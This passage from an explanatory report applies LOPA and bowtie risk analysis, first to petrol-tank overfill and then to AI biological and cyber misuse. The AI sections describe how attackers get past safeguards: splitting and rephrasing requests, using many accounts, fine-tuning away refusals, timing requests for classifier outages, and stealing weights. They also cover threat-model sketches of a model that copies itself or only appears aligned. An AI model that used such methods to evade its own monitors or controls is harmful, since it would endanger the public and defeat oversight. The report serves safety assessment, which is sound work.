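| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
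| Inlet valve fails open | 0.02 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **Total** | | | | | | | **2.19 × 10⁻⁵** |

The enabling condition for the gauge and the valve is the fraction of the year when a tank is filling. It is 1 for the three human errors because their frequencies include only mistakes made during the 50 fills.

The total comes to one explosion in about 46,000 years. Chambers sets the target at 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in ten million years, because the explosion could harm members of the public outside the depot. The PFD needed from a further layer is:

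10⁻⁷ ÷ (2.19 × 10⁻⁵) = 4.56 × 10⁻³

The new layer could therefore fail at most about once in every 219 times it was needed. That puts it in SIL 2, so the company would have to build it to IEC 61511.

### Why the analyst has to add up the causes

Some analysts prepare a separate sheet for each initiating event and design the new layer for the worst one. In this example, the three human errors tie for worst, at 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ a year each. The calculation would then be:

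10⁻⁷ ÷ (6.00 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.67 × 10⁻²

This suggests a SIL 1 system, which is easier to achieve. But the new layer would have to deal with all five causes, and a PFD of 0.0167 would still leave the total at 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year, almost four times the target.

Other analysts consider only one initiating event. Chambers has seen many studies that took their only cause from one line of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). An analyst who picked only the faulty valve in this example would have arrived at a PFD of 0.15, which does not require a SIL-rated system.

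### Why the alarm earns no credit when the gauge fails

The alarm has a PFD of 0.1 when a delivery goes to the wrong tank, because the gauge it relies on still works. If the gauge sticks, the PFD is 1 because the alarm will not sound, as happened on Tank 912 at Buncefield.

In a LOPA, a layer's PFD has to be the probability that the layer fails *given that this initiating event has happened*. An alarm that works nine out of ten times it is needed might still fail every time the gauge fails.

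The alarm also gets no credit when the inlet valve fails, even though the gauge still works. The alarm may sound, but an operator can't stop the flow with a valve that won't close. The HSE guidance excludes a layer that relies on the failed part, whether to detect the problem or to respond to it.

Mistakenly giving the alarm a tenfold credit against the stuck gauge would lower Chambers's total by only about 13%, because the three human errors contribute most of the risk. The mistake would matter more if the gauge failed once a year instead of once in ten years. The correct total would then be 5.15 × 10⁻⁵, but the mistaken credit would lower it to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵. This is the same as the correct total for the better gauge, so the result would not reflect the higher failure rate at all.

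Chambers's example may contain another shared part. The second operator stops the delivery by setting off the high-level trip, and the third layer is the same trip acting automatically. If both rely on the same shut-off valve, a stuck valve would disable both, and the strictest rule would allow credit for only one of them. The total would then rise to 2.19 × 10⁻⁴, and the further layer would need a PFD of 4.56 × 10⁻⁴, which is in SIL 3.

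The depot would also need that PFD if it replaced the existing trip with the new system, because it would lose the credit for the old trip.

### The 2009 review of 15 studies

After Buncefield, fuel companies sent their LOPA studies to HSE, which asked its Health and Safety Laboratory to examine a sample. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* tabulates the figures from all 15 studies the laboratory received and discusses seven of them in detail, calling the companies A to G.

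The reviewers worked only from the documents, so some of their criticisms may reflect poor descriptions of the sites. Neither the laboratory nor HSE endorsed the companies' figures.

In 11 of the 15 studies, the two layers of protection were an alarm from the tank gauge and a separate high-level alarm, and both relied on an operator to stop the flow. In the other four, the second layer was an automatic trip. None of the studies claimed that its overfill protection complied fully with IEC 61511, though one had assessed an existing system against the standard.

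#### Shared parts and double counting

Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent. Company B described its two alarms as independent, but both appeared to run through the same programmable controller. At Company E, the same operator seemed to respond to both alarms, so the reviewers said one of the layers should lose its credit. Company G counted gauge failure as an initiating event and then took credit for an alarm from the same gauge.

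Double counting also affected the conditional modifiers. Company A gave a probability of 0.1 that anyone would be in the danger area, and another 0.1 that the accident would be fatal. It justified the second figure by saying that few people worked on the site, but the first figure had already accounted for that. The second figure should have been the probability that someone in the danger area would die. If that probability was close to 1, the mistake made the risk look about ten times lower than it was.

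#### Initiating events that almost never happen

Several studies broke an initiating event into steps, gave each step a small probability and multiplied them together. Company D did this for a ship that delivers too much petrol:

4 deliveries a year × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.001 × 1/9 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year

The four decimals are the probabilities of a failed check of the fuel on board, incorrect paperwork, and each of two operators failing to notice the rising level. The fraction is the chance that a particular tank is affected. The result is one excessive delivery in 300 million years, before any credit for protection layers. In Chambers's example, a ship sends too much once every four years.

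The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. The reviewers pointed out that both operators appeared to rely on the tank gauge, as did one of the alarms later credited as a layer. A single stuck gauge could therefore cause several of the failures that Company D had treated as independent.

#### Default values and borrowed numbers

The most common problem in the HSE review was that companies took figures from the tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. They usually assumed a failure probability of 0.1 for the gauge and another 0.1 for the operator. Because either failure defeats the alarm layer, the layer's PFD is:

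1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Nine of the 15 studies gave at least one layer a PFD of exactly 0.19. The reviewers thought this could be a reasonable minimum, but the studies they examined closely did not support it with evidence from the site. Equipment and staff were probably not equally reliable at all those depots.

Company B estimated some of its human errors with HEART, a method that accounts for the task and the conditions in which people do it. The company estimated that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank in 4.8% of deliveries. Company E used a probability of 0.1% for entering a wrong level into the software that calculated the free space. The tasks weren't identical, but the comparison shows how much the estimate can depend on whether someone studies the actual job.

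Company B took other error probabilities from a worked example published after Buncefield. That example used fictitious numbers because its only purpose was to demonstrate the method.

Company E's study listed a level sensor as tested once a year but mistakenly used a one-month interval to calculate its PFD. This gave 0.00037 instead of about 0.0045, making the sensor look 12 times more reliable. The study could not have claimed credit for either figure, because the sensor belonged to a system that did not meet IEC 61511.

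#### Credit for training and procedures

Company G multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these reduced the calculated frequency tenfold, as much as a working protection layer would. The reviewers said that both figures should be removed.

Training can still affect a LOPA by making an operator more likely to respond correctly to an alarm. That effect should be included in the PFD of the layer that includes the operator, so crediting training separately would count it twice.

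#### The missing sensitivity analyses

A sensitivity analysis varies one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Only one of the 15 studies included such an analysis, and it varied a single figure.

In his example, Chambers uses a probability of 0.03 for calm weather, while Company B used 0.461, based on records from the nearest weather station. Putting Company B's figure into Chambers's calculation raises the total from 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.37 × 10⁻⁴ explosions a year. The further layer would then need a PFD of about 0.0003 instead of 0.0046, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

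The two figures are for different places and may define calm weather differently. An analyst may be unsure which definition applies, and the choice could change the equipment the site has to buy.

### How far the inputs differed

The appendix to the HSE review allows a comparison across the whole sample. One row gives a probability of 10 for a fatal injury, which is impossible, and the main text of the review gives 1.0 for the same study. Leaving that row out, the remaining 14 studies had these totals:

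| Total for each study | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events a year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | about 50,000 |
| Conditional modifiers multiplied together | 0.00039 | 0.0675 | about 170 |
| PFDs of all layers multiplied together | about 0.001 | 0.19 | about 190 |

These totals are more useful than the individual columns in the appendix because companies sometimes put different items under the same heading. For example, Company G puts its credit for training in the column for the probability of death.

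Some of the differences are real, since the sites stored different fuels and received different numbers of deliveries. The lowest initiating frequency comes from Company A, for 14 ethanol deliveries a year, and the highest from Company B, for 192 petrol deliveries. But Company B's figure per delivery is still more than 3,000 times Company A's. Worse staff and equipment are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

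Company B combined the highest initiating frequency with the lowest product of conditional modifiers, so its errors may have partly cancelled out. The reviewers recalculated its result with modifiers and layers they considered more realistic and got 0.008 accidents a year, 21 times the company's figure. They also suspected that the company's initiating frequencies were too high, so their own total could have been too high as well.

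### What the companies did with the answers

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or improved overfill system with a SIL rating. The reviewers considered this a good outcome, given the weaknesses they had found.

Some companies chose better protection than their calculations required. Company D's LOPA showed that it needed a further layer with a PFD of 0.076, but its consultant recommended an automatic system with a PFD of 0.005. The reviewers thought uncertainty about the data might have influenced the consultant. Company F calculated that it needed no SIL-rated system but later decided to install one at SIL 2.

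These decisions suggest that engineers did not rely on the final number alone. But a similar calculation could also support making no changes, and three studies concluded that their existing protection met the target. One of them, Company A's, had the lowest initiating frequency in the sample. The reviewers considered its initiating frequencies too low and asked for a detailed check before anyone accepted the result.

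The HSE guidance, published a few months after the review, lists the common mistakes and requires a sensitivity analysis. CDOIF's *PSLG Other Products in Scope* (2025), from a joint forum of industry, unions and regulators, reports that operators have since used the guidance to make detailed estimates of the risk of overfilling petrol tanks. The guidance's benchmark for petrol tanks is fully automatic overfill protection that meets at least SIL 1, so a depot has to show more than a favourable LOPA.

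## What an AI misuse bowtie contains

Suppose a company has an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the company controls. People use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Only the company has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them could run the model elsewhere.

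The example is invented, but its bowtie follows the same rules as a petrol tank's. The hazard is the dangerous capability, and a good description includes the setting, such as "operating a public, hosted model that can give substantial help with making a biological weapon". The word "hosted" matters because most of the company's safeguards work only on its own service.

The team also has to define substantial help, because some help, such as a fact from a standard textbook, makes little difference. One option is to set a minimum uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using the model. That requires estimating what the person could have done without the model, and Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this baseline is often hard to establish.

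### Choosing the top event

The team could consider three top events:

- someone bypasses a safeguard;
- a malicious user receives substantial help;
- the weights leave the company's control.

Bypassing a safeguard usually means a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. A company can count the jailbreaks it finds, so this top event is easy to track. But a jailbreak is the failure of a barrier, like the stuck gauge on Tank 912. It may cause no harm, because another safeguard blocks the answer or because the person is a researcher testing the model. A diagram with this top event would also leave out a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model without using the company's service.

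Losing the weights is a loss of control, since the company can't recall the copies. But a user can get dangerous help from the hosted service without the weights, so this diagram would leave out every misuse of the service.

Substantial help to a malicious user covers both routes. At that point, someone who intends harm is better able to cause it, but nobody has been hurt yet, as with an overflowing petrol tank. The drawback is that this event is harder to detect than a petrol spill, which anyone nearby can see and smell. The company may not know it has happened, because a user can hide their intentions and collect the help in small pieces over several weeks.

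The choice determines where each of the company's measures goes. In the table below, a classifier is a program that sorts text as harmful or harmless. DNA screening is a check by firms that make DNA to order, and these firms can refuse a dangerous request.

| Measure | Top event: safeguard bypassed | Top event: substantial help received | Top event: weights lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Its failure can be the top event | Left | Right, but a thief can remove it |
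| Classifier that blocks answers | Right | Left | Not on the diagram |
| Suspending the user's account | Right | Left if it happens in time | Not on the diagram |
| Security around the weights | Not on the diagram | Left, against theft | Left |
| DNA screening | Right | Right | Right |

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose malicious users make 1,000 dangerous requests a year. The model fails to refuse 10% of them, and the classifier misses 10% of the answers that follow:

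1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bypassed refusals a year

100 × 0.1 = 10 cases of dangerous help a year

With the same model and users, the company would report 100 top events a year under one definition and 10 under another. The calculated frequency of an attack would be the same under both, because the calculation includes the classifier's 10% failure rate whichever side of the diagram the classifier is on.

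However, moving the classifier to the right of the diagram lowers the standard it has to meet, from stopping the threat completely to reducing the harm. A classifier that removes the most dangerous details from an answer but lets the rest through could be good enough on the right, but not on the left if what remains is still substantial help. A company that chose a bypassed safeguard as its top event could therefore make a weak classifier look acceptable.

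The best top event for a general misuse bowtie is that a malicious user receives substantial help. A company that wants to examine its security more closely can draw a second bowtie for the loss of its model weights.

The worst credible consequence is an attack that kills many people. The user might also fail and injure only themselves or people nearby, or pass the help on to someone more capable. The company has few barriers on this side of the diagram. Suspending the account stops further help but can't take back what the user has already read. Most of the mitigation barriers belong to other organizations, such as DNA suppliers, the police and health services.

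### Five threats and their barriers

In an AI misuse bowtie, the threat is a person who wants dangerous help. A jailbreak is a degradation factor, because it weakens the model's refusals but does no harm unless such a person uses it. The team still needs several threat lines, because a barrier that stops one attacker may not stop another.

| Threat | Barriers that may stand on its line |
|---|---|
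| An unskilled user asks the hosted model for help | Trained refusal; classifier that blocks; monitoring that leads to suspension |
| A skilled jailbreaker works on the hosted model | Classifier that blocks; monitoring that leads to suspension |
| A malicious person uses a trusted-access account | Check before access; monitoring that leads to suspension |
| A customer retrains the hosted model to give dangerous help | Check that rejects harmful training examples; classifier that blocks; monitoring that leads to suspension |
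| An intruder or insider steals the weights | Security that detects and stops the copying |

**The unskilled user** asks directly or changes a few words after a refusal. Each of the three barriers on this line could stop this user. But if a jailbreaker publishes a method that works, the unskilled user can copy it, so the team should record published jailbreaks as a degradation factor here too.

**The skilled jailbreaker** has more patience and more methods. According to a report on safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, an attacker can rephrase a request, split it into steps that look harmless, or spread the steps across several accounts. Attackers also learn from their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker whose first 100 attempts inform the next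 one. The table leaves trained refusal off this line because a jailbreaker can, by definition, get past it. The other two barriers belong there only if the company has tested them against people with similar skills.

**Trusted-access accounts** exist because some people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a developer gives verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines. The malicious person could be one of those researchers or someone who has stolen a login. Either way, the classifier may no longer block the answer. The Forum suggests extra monitoring for such accounts but adds that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable where the work is sensitive or classified. The check before access would then be the only barrier left, and it would not stop a researcher who became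 malicious after passing it.

**Retraining by a customer** is possible where the company offers fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. The company could use a classifier to reject harmful examples, or compare the model before and after fine-tuning and withhold a version that has become less safe. The Forum lists these controls among promising research directions, so a team should confirm that they exist before drawing them on the diagram. The classifier on the model's answers is a separate program, so fine-tuning the model does not damage it, but the company still has to run it on the answers from the customer's version.

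**Stolen weights** let a thief bypass the hosted service. The company's classifiers do not run on the thief's computers, and the thief has no account to suspend. The model's trained refusals are still in the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning on examples that nobody checks. If a team draws one row of barriers and connects every threat to it, the diagram will show this threat as well protected when trained refusals are its only protection.

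The thief and the weapon maker may be different people. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. This makes it less likely that one person would do both. But a thief could sell or publish the weights, and then the weapon maker would not need to steal anything.

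Each threat also needs a more exact description than "malicious user". For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang compared how 12 developers' safety policies described attackers in April 2026. Amazon's policy referred to "a non-subject matter expert" in weapons, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. The start-up Magic gave the most detailed description: a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing power and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate.

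Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. In a bowtie, the team can check each barrier against these attributes. For instance, a limit on daily requests might stop an attacker who has a weekend but not one who has three months.

### Sorting the safeguards

Companies use many safeguards that are not barriers. The CCPS and EI rules sort the most common ones as follows:

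| Safeguard | Place in the bowtie |
|---|---|
| Classifier linked to blocking | Prevention barrier, if effective against that threat |
| Classifier that only records a warning | Part of a barrier |
| Monitoring linked to suspension | Prevention barrier, if fast enough |
| Training the model to refuse | Prevention barrier against some threats |
| Identity check that can deny access | Prevention barrier against people who cannot pass it |
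| Red-teaming | Degradation control |
| Bug bounty | Degradation control |
| Usage policy | Support for account suspension |
| Test of dangerous capabilities | Evidence about the hazard |
| Filtering of training data | Reduction of the hazard |

Like a gas detector, a classifier achieves nothing until a person or system responds to it. The Frontier Model Forum pairs detection with a response, which may be to block the answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police. Some classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it before the user has read the important part.

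Account suspension is often slower. If a user can get all the help they need in a two-hour conversation and staff review warnings once a day, the suspension will usually come too late to prevent the top event. The same review could stop a user whose project needs questions over several weeks. The team can keep suspension on the left side of the bowtie as a barrier against the slower user, but should not claim that it stops the faster one. The team should also ask whether a suspended user can open another account.

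Training the model to refuse is harder to classify. It covers all three steps within a single model, which recognises a dangerous request, decides against answering and declines. This training can stop an unskilled user by itself. But the Forum points out that it changes the model's behaviour without removing its capabilities, so a jailbreak can bring the dangerous answer back.

In red-teaming, skilled people attack the system to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report them. Both can be very valuable, but neither blocks a malicious user's request. Finding a jailbreak makes the model no safer until someone repairs the classifier. The Forum's report likewise discusses both as ways of testing safeguards.

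A usage policy can forbid questions about weapons, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Its practical use is to give staff clear grounds for closing that person's account.

Tests of dangerous capabilities belong at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using them to support an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. If that argument fails, the tests still help describe the hazard, but they cannot stop anyone from misusing the model's capabilities.

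Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training. The equivalent in the depot would be to store less petrol, or a less flammable liquid. Filtering can be better than adding a barrier, since no one can extract information that the model does not contain, even after a jailbreak or a theft.

The Forum gives several reasons why filtering may not remove the hazard completely:

- Vaccine research and weapons development draw on some of the same knowledge, so a thorough filter would also make the model worse at medicine.
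- A model may work out a dangerous method by combining facts that are harmless separately.
- A user can put the missing knowledge back by including it in a request or by fine-tuning the model.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, also aims to reduce the hazard. The Forum says fine-tuning on a small set of examples may reverse the unlearning. A team that relies on either method should test how much help the model can still give, then draw the bowtie for the hazard that remains.

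### What open-weight release removes

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. This lets researchers study the model and businesses adapt it, and it makes AI less dependent on a few companies. But if the model has a dangerous capability, open-weight release also removes almost every barrier on the hosted-service lines.

After the release, the developer can't block answers, suspend users or see what people ask their own copies of the model. Zhang adds that users can disable external filters, fine-tune away the model's refusals and introduce new harmful capabilities. Securing the weights against theft no longer protects anything, because anyone can download them for free.

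The differences between the attackers also shrink. A skilled person can remove the refusals once and publish the altered model for unskilled people to download. Neither group needs a trusted-access account or the developer's fine-tuning service. The bowtie's five lines become one short line from a person with a suitable computer to substantial help.

Other companies may offer the published model through their own hosted services, with classifiers and monitoring. These barriers protect only those services, and an attacker can run the model privately instead. A licence that forbids misuse doesn't solve this, because such terms are often of limited use in preventing unauthorised use or distribution, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024).

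The loss is also permanent. A company that discovers a serious fault in a hosted model can withdraw it that day, but it cannot withdraw weights that are already out. Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a risk in its own right, for both leaked and published weights. The remaining protections are whatever the developer did to reduce the hazard before the release and the barriers that other people run between dangerous help and an attack.

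Gipiškis and colleagues also point out that one developer's release can undermine another's restrictions. If an open-weight model is as capable as a hosted one, a malicious user can use it instead. The hosted model's bowtie may still be accurate, but its barriers would do less to prevent the final harm.

Open-weight models can be nearly as capable as closed ones. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang also cites an estimate that, across a wider range of abilities, open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six months to a year. If these figures are right, a company should expect its barriers to become less useful within about a year, unless the next open-weight models lack the capability.

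### Bowties in the AI literature

Researchers have published several short AI bowties, mainly to illustrate the method. These examples show how easy it is to break the drawing rules when the hazard is a model.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends bowties to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. In one example, the top event is that users bypass safeguards on an API, such as request limits. The causes include opening several accounts, stealing other users' access keys and sharing one key between devices. The preventive controls include better authentication and a limit on how many devices can use a key at once.

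This part of the example is good because the causes are specific and a reader can see which control addresses which cause. The right side of the bowtie contains automatic alerts, human review and account suspension. Koessler and Schuett list these separately, but they are parts of a single barrier. That barrier comes after the top event only because the top event is a bypassed safeguard. If the top event were dangerous help instead, the same barrier could move to the left side.

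Koessler and Schuett's other example is a model that copies itself during or soon after training. The top event here is a real loss of control, and one suggested control, keeping the model on computers with no outside connection, could prevent it. But physical access controls appear again on the right side of the bowtie. If these are the same controls that failed to prevent the copying, they shouldn't count twice. Koessler and Schuett also list the event "going unnoticed" as a consequence, but it would fit better as a degradation factor, since it stops people from responding but harms nobody directly.

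They also warn that some bowties would show an attacker where the defences are weak, which matters more for AI than for petrol. A company may therefore have to keep its detailed diagram secret and publish a simpler one, making it harder for outsiders to check whether the barriers are real.

The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues includes a sketch closer to the invented company's bowtie. Its hazard is a model that can produce harmful outputs, and its event is the model providing information on how to create biological weapons. This correctly separates a capability that is always present from the moment someone gets access to it.

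The causes that Gipiškis and colleagues suggest are weaker. They are dangerous training data, which helps create the hazard, and a lack of fine-tuning before release, which is a missing barrier. Neither would lead to the event unless somebody asked for the information, but the causes do not include such a person. For the same reason, the two preventive measures do not fit where the sketch puts them. Filtering the training data reduces the hazard, and red-teaming finds faults.

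The sketch places output filtering on the reactive (right) side, along with "know your customer" checks, which establish who a user is. This is correct for filtering only if "providing" an answer means writing it, so that the filter acts after the event. It is better to define the event as the user receiving the answer, because text that nobody receives can't help anyone build a weapon. The filter then acts before the event and should be able to stop it completely. Under either definition, an identity check belongs on the left if its purpose is to deny access, though it could also have a role on the right by helping the police find the user.

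Touzet and colleagues sketch a bowtie for a different danger, in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Their causes include a model that improves itself rapidly and one that only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive barriers are red-teaming, limits on computing resources, and interpretability tools, which help researchers examine what happens inside a model. Only the limits on computing could stop anything by themselves, and only if the model can't get around them. Red-teaming and interpretability tools could reveal a problem, but someone would then have to act.

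A more basic difficulty is that their right side includes human oversight as a barrier, although the top event is that humans have lost effective control. Oversight could still work if the loss were partial, for instance if staff could no longer direct the agent but could cut off its power. The diagram would need to specify which controls had failed and which remained. It also lists an agent pursuing its own goals and an agent acquiring new resources as consequences, but both are steps on the way to harm.

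A team could turn Google DeepMind's approach to misuse into a bowtie. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups the company's measures into security for the weights, measures built into the model by training, and measures around the deployed system. All three aim to block access to dangerous capabilities, so they would go on the left side. Unlike the published bowties above, this grouping separates the defence against theft from the defences on the hosted service.

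### What agent developers drew

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers to draw bowties during hour-long interviews for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers were building AI agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Each chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, then added its causes and consequences and the controls on both sides. Most of their concerns were about unreliable or insecure products rather than weapons.

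Many controls in the diagrams worked by restricting what the agent could do on its own. In 15 interviews, developers described limiting how freely it could adapt, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Others restricted its tools or made it ask a person for approval. These restrictions reduce the risk, but they also remove some of the reasons for building an agent. Similarly, a classifier on a hosted model that catches more dangerous requests will usually block more legitimate ones.

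Some of the controls would qualify as barriers. One developer's agent had to get a person's confirmation before it ran a deletion command, which could stop a mistaken deletion if the person understood the request. Another developer made the agent's actions reversible, which would be a mitigation barrier. But 13 developers relied on making the agent's behaviour more visible, with notices, explanations or records of its sources. These help people spot mistakes but don't stop the agent from making them.

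Instructions to the agent raise the same question as usage policies. One developer told Lee and colleagues that the agent could violate its rules, so the constraints were not really constraints. A rule that the agent can ignore should not have its own box on a bowtie, but a permission system that denies the agent access to a file could, because it works whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

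The developers also lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked, so the controls might not count as auditable. In 15 interviews, developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. One team depended on a tool with a known weakness that the tool's owners did not consider a priority. A bowtie can show such a dependency, but someone with authority over both teams still has to get the tool fixed.

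Lee and colleagues used the bowtie to organise the interviews and did not compare it with another method. Their results therefore provide evidence about the controls IBM's developers used, but little evidence about whether drawing a bowtie made the products safer.

### A bowtie for cyber misuse

If the dangerous capability is breaking into computer systems, the team can keep the shape of the diagram and most of the barriers on the hosted service. Other parts have to change:

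| Part | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A hosted model that can help make a biological weapon | A hosted model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software |
| Top event | A malicious user receives substantial help | A malicious user receives a working attack, or gets the model to start one |
| Extra threat | None | An outsider takes over another customer's AI agent |
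| Extra prevention barrier | None | Restrictions on what the model can do from the company's computers |
| Mitigation barriers | DNA screening, health services | Software repairs, network defences, backups |

A model can describe how to make a biological weapon, but a person still has to obtain the materials and do the practical work. An AI agent with internet access, however, may be able to carry out a cyberattack itself. The harm from the attack could follow the top event within minutes, so a mitigation barrier that depends on a meeting the next morning would act too late. Backups and automatic network defences have to be in place beforehand.

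Because the agent uses tools, the company can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to networks and files, or require a person's approval before it runs any code. A sandbox can stop an attack that the agent launches from the company's computers, but not one that the user carries out by copying the code and running it elsewhere. The team should therefore draw the sandbox only on the path where the agent launches the attack itself.

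Trusted access is likely to matter more in the cyber version. Defenders need to find the same weaknesses as attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such knowledge would make models much less useful for security work. A company may therefore restrict the full capability to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. It then relies more on vetting users before giving them access and monitoring their accounts afterward.

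The attackers may also be more capable. The policies that Zhang compared describe cyber attackers ranging from a "low-skilled actor" at Microsoft to "well-resourced state actors" at Google DeepMind. A state might be able to steal the weights as well as misuse the hosted service. A team considering state attackers should give the theft line as much attention as the others, because the company's classifiers and account checks would not apply to stolen weights.

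## How often safeguards are tested when the cause is a person

To turn a misuse bowtie into a LOPA, the analyst needs to know how many times a year each threat tests the safeguards. Engineers call each test a demand. For a petrol tank, the analyst can start from records of how often gauges stick or staff misdirect deliveries. In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) describe initiating events as unplanned and say that analysts estimate their frequency from field data. Misuse is planned, and nobody has records of most of the people who might try it.

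A person who hears that a company's safeguards are weak may well try more often to get past them, whereas a gauge doesn't stick more often because the alarm is weak. The initiating frequency and the PFD can then rise together, although LOPA multiplies them as if they were independent.

### Choosing the moment and learning from refusals

A PFD is an average over time. Suppose a classifier is off for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. A request sent at a random moment has a 1% chance of arriving while the classifier is off. An attacker who can tell when it is off will wait and send the request then, so the PFD for that attacker is 1.

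Attackers also learn from refusals. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.02% chance of getting through, the second 0.04%, and so on up to 2% on the hundredth. The first ten attempts have an average pass rate of 0.11%, so a tester who stops there would estimate a 10% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, when the actual chance is 64%.

Automated tests are especially likely to miss this. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, they are easy to repeat and can cover many topics, but they represent the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. The company can learn too, by training its classifier on the jailbreaks it catches, so the pass rate may also fall between attempts.

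### Failure per prompt, per account and per attacker

A safeguard that "fails 1% of the time" could fail for 1% of prompts, 1% of accounts or 1% of attackers. An attacker can open many accounts and send many prompts from each, so these probabilities can be very different.

Suppose that each prompt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and the company never bans anyone, the chance of at least one pass is:

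1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Now suppose that each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability 0.2. On any attempt, the chance of a pass is 0.01 and the chance of a ban is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Otherwise the attacker simply tries again. The chance of a pass before a ban is therefore:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.198) = 0.048

The account lasts for about five attempts on average. If the attacker has ten fresh accounts, the chance that at least one of them gets a prompt through is:

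1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ = 0.39

The table applies these figures to 20 attackers a year.

| What each attacker can do | Chance of at least one pass | Credit | Attackers who get through each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one prompt | 0.01 | 100-fold | 0.2 |
| Use one account until it is banned | 0.048 | 21-fold | 1.0 |
| Use ten accounts until they are banned | 0.39 | 2.6-fold | 7.8 |
| Send 100 prompts with no bans | 0.63 | 1.6-fold | 12.7 |

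The classifier is equally good in every row. An analyst who counts attackers as demands but uses the PFD for a single prompt would expect 0.2 successful attackers a year. If each attacker has ten accounts, the correct figure is about 39 times that.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened before.
- The company decides on a ban immediately after each blocked attempt.
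- The company cannot link a fresh account to the banned ones.
- The attacker keeps going until a prompt gets through or the accounts run out.
- One pass is enough.

The first assumption can make the result too high or too low. If half the attackers have a method that works 2% of the time and the other half have nothing that works, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%. But without bans, only 43% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts, because half of them never can. Learning raises the figure, as in the earlier example.

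The last assumption is usually too pessimistic for a long project, which may need dozens of answers. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, can get the remaining answers with little extra effort.

### The cost of coming back

If the company in this example improved its classifier enough to halve the pass rate to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of success with ten accounts would fall from 39% to 22%. Raising the ban probability from 0.2 to 0.5 instead would lower it to 18%. Limiting the attacker to one account would lower it to 4.8%, even with the original classifier.

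The credit for blocking and banning therefore depends on how reliably the company detects failed attempts and how hard it is for the attacker to return. A banned attacker can return within minutes if a new account needs only an email address, but may have to steal or buy an identity if the company requires a verified one. An analyst should not give a ban much credit without evidence of how hard it is to return.

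The attacker may not need to return to the same company. In its case for a common standard, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of several developers' safeguards, warns that people blocked by one model could look for another that will help them.

### Cyber LOPA

Chemical plants also face planned attacks, because someone can break into the computers that run them. Tantawy and colleagues extended LOPA to cover such attacks. The plant in their example has a control system that runs the process and a safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. LOPA normally treats the two as independent. But if a data link connects them, an attacker who takes over the control system may be able to reach the safety system too.

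Cyber LOPA adds a cyberattack on the control system to the calculation as an initiating event with its own yearly frequency. It also adds two ways for the safety system to fail: an attacker can break into it directly or reach it through the control system.

The worked example is an overflow from a simulated chemical reactor with real control equipment at Qatar University. The target is one overflow in a million years. Let *a* be the probability that a direct attack defeats the safety system, and *b* the probability that an attacker who already has the control system can get across the link. The highest acceptable probability of a physical failure in the safety system is then:

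(1 − 149*a* − 7.6*b*(1 − *a*)) ÷ (117(1 − *a*) − 7.6*b*(1 − *a*))

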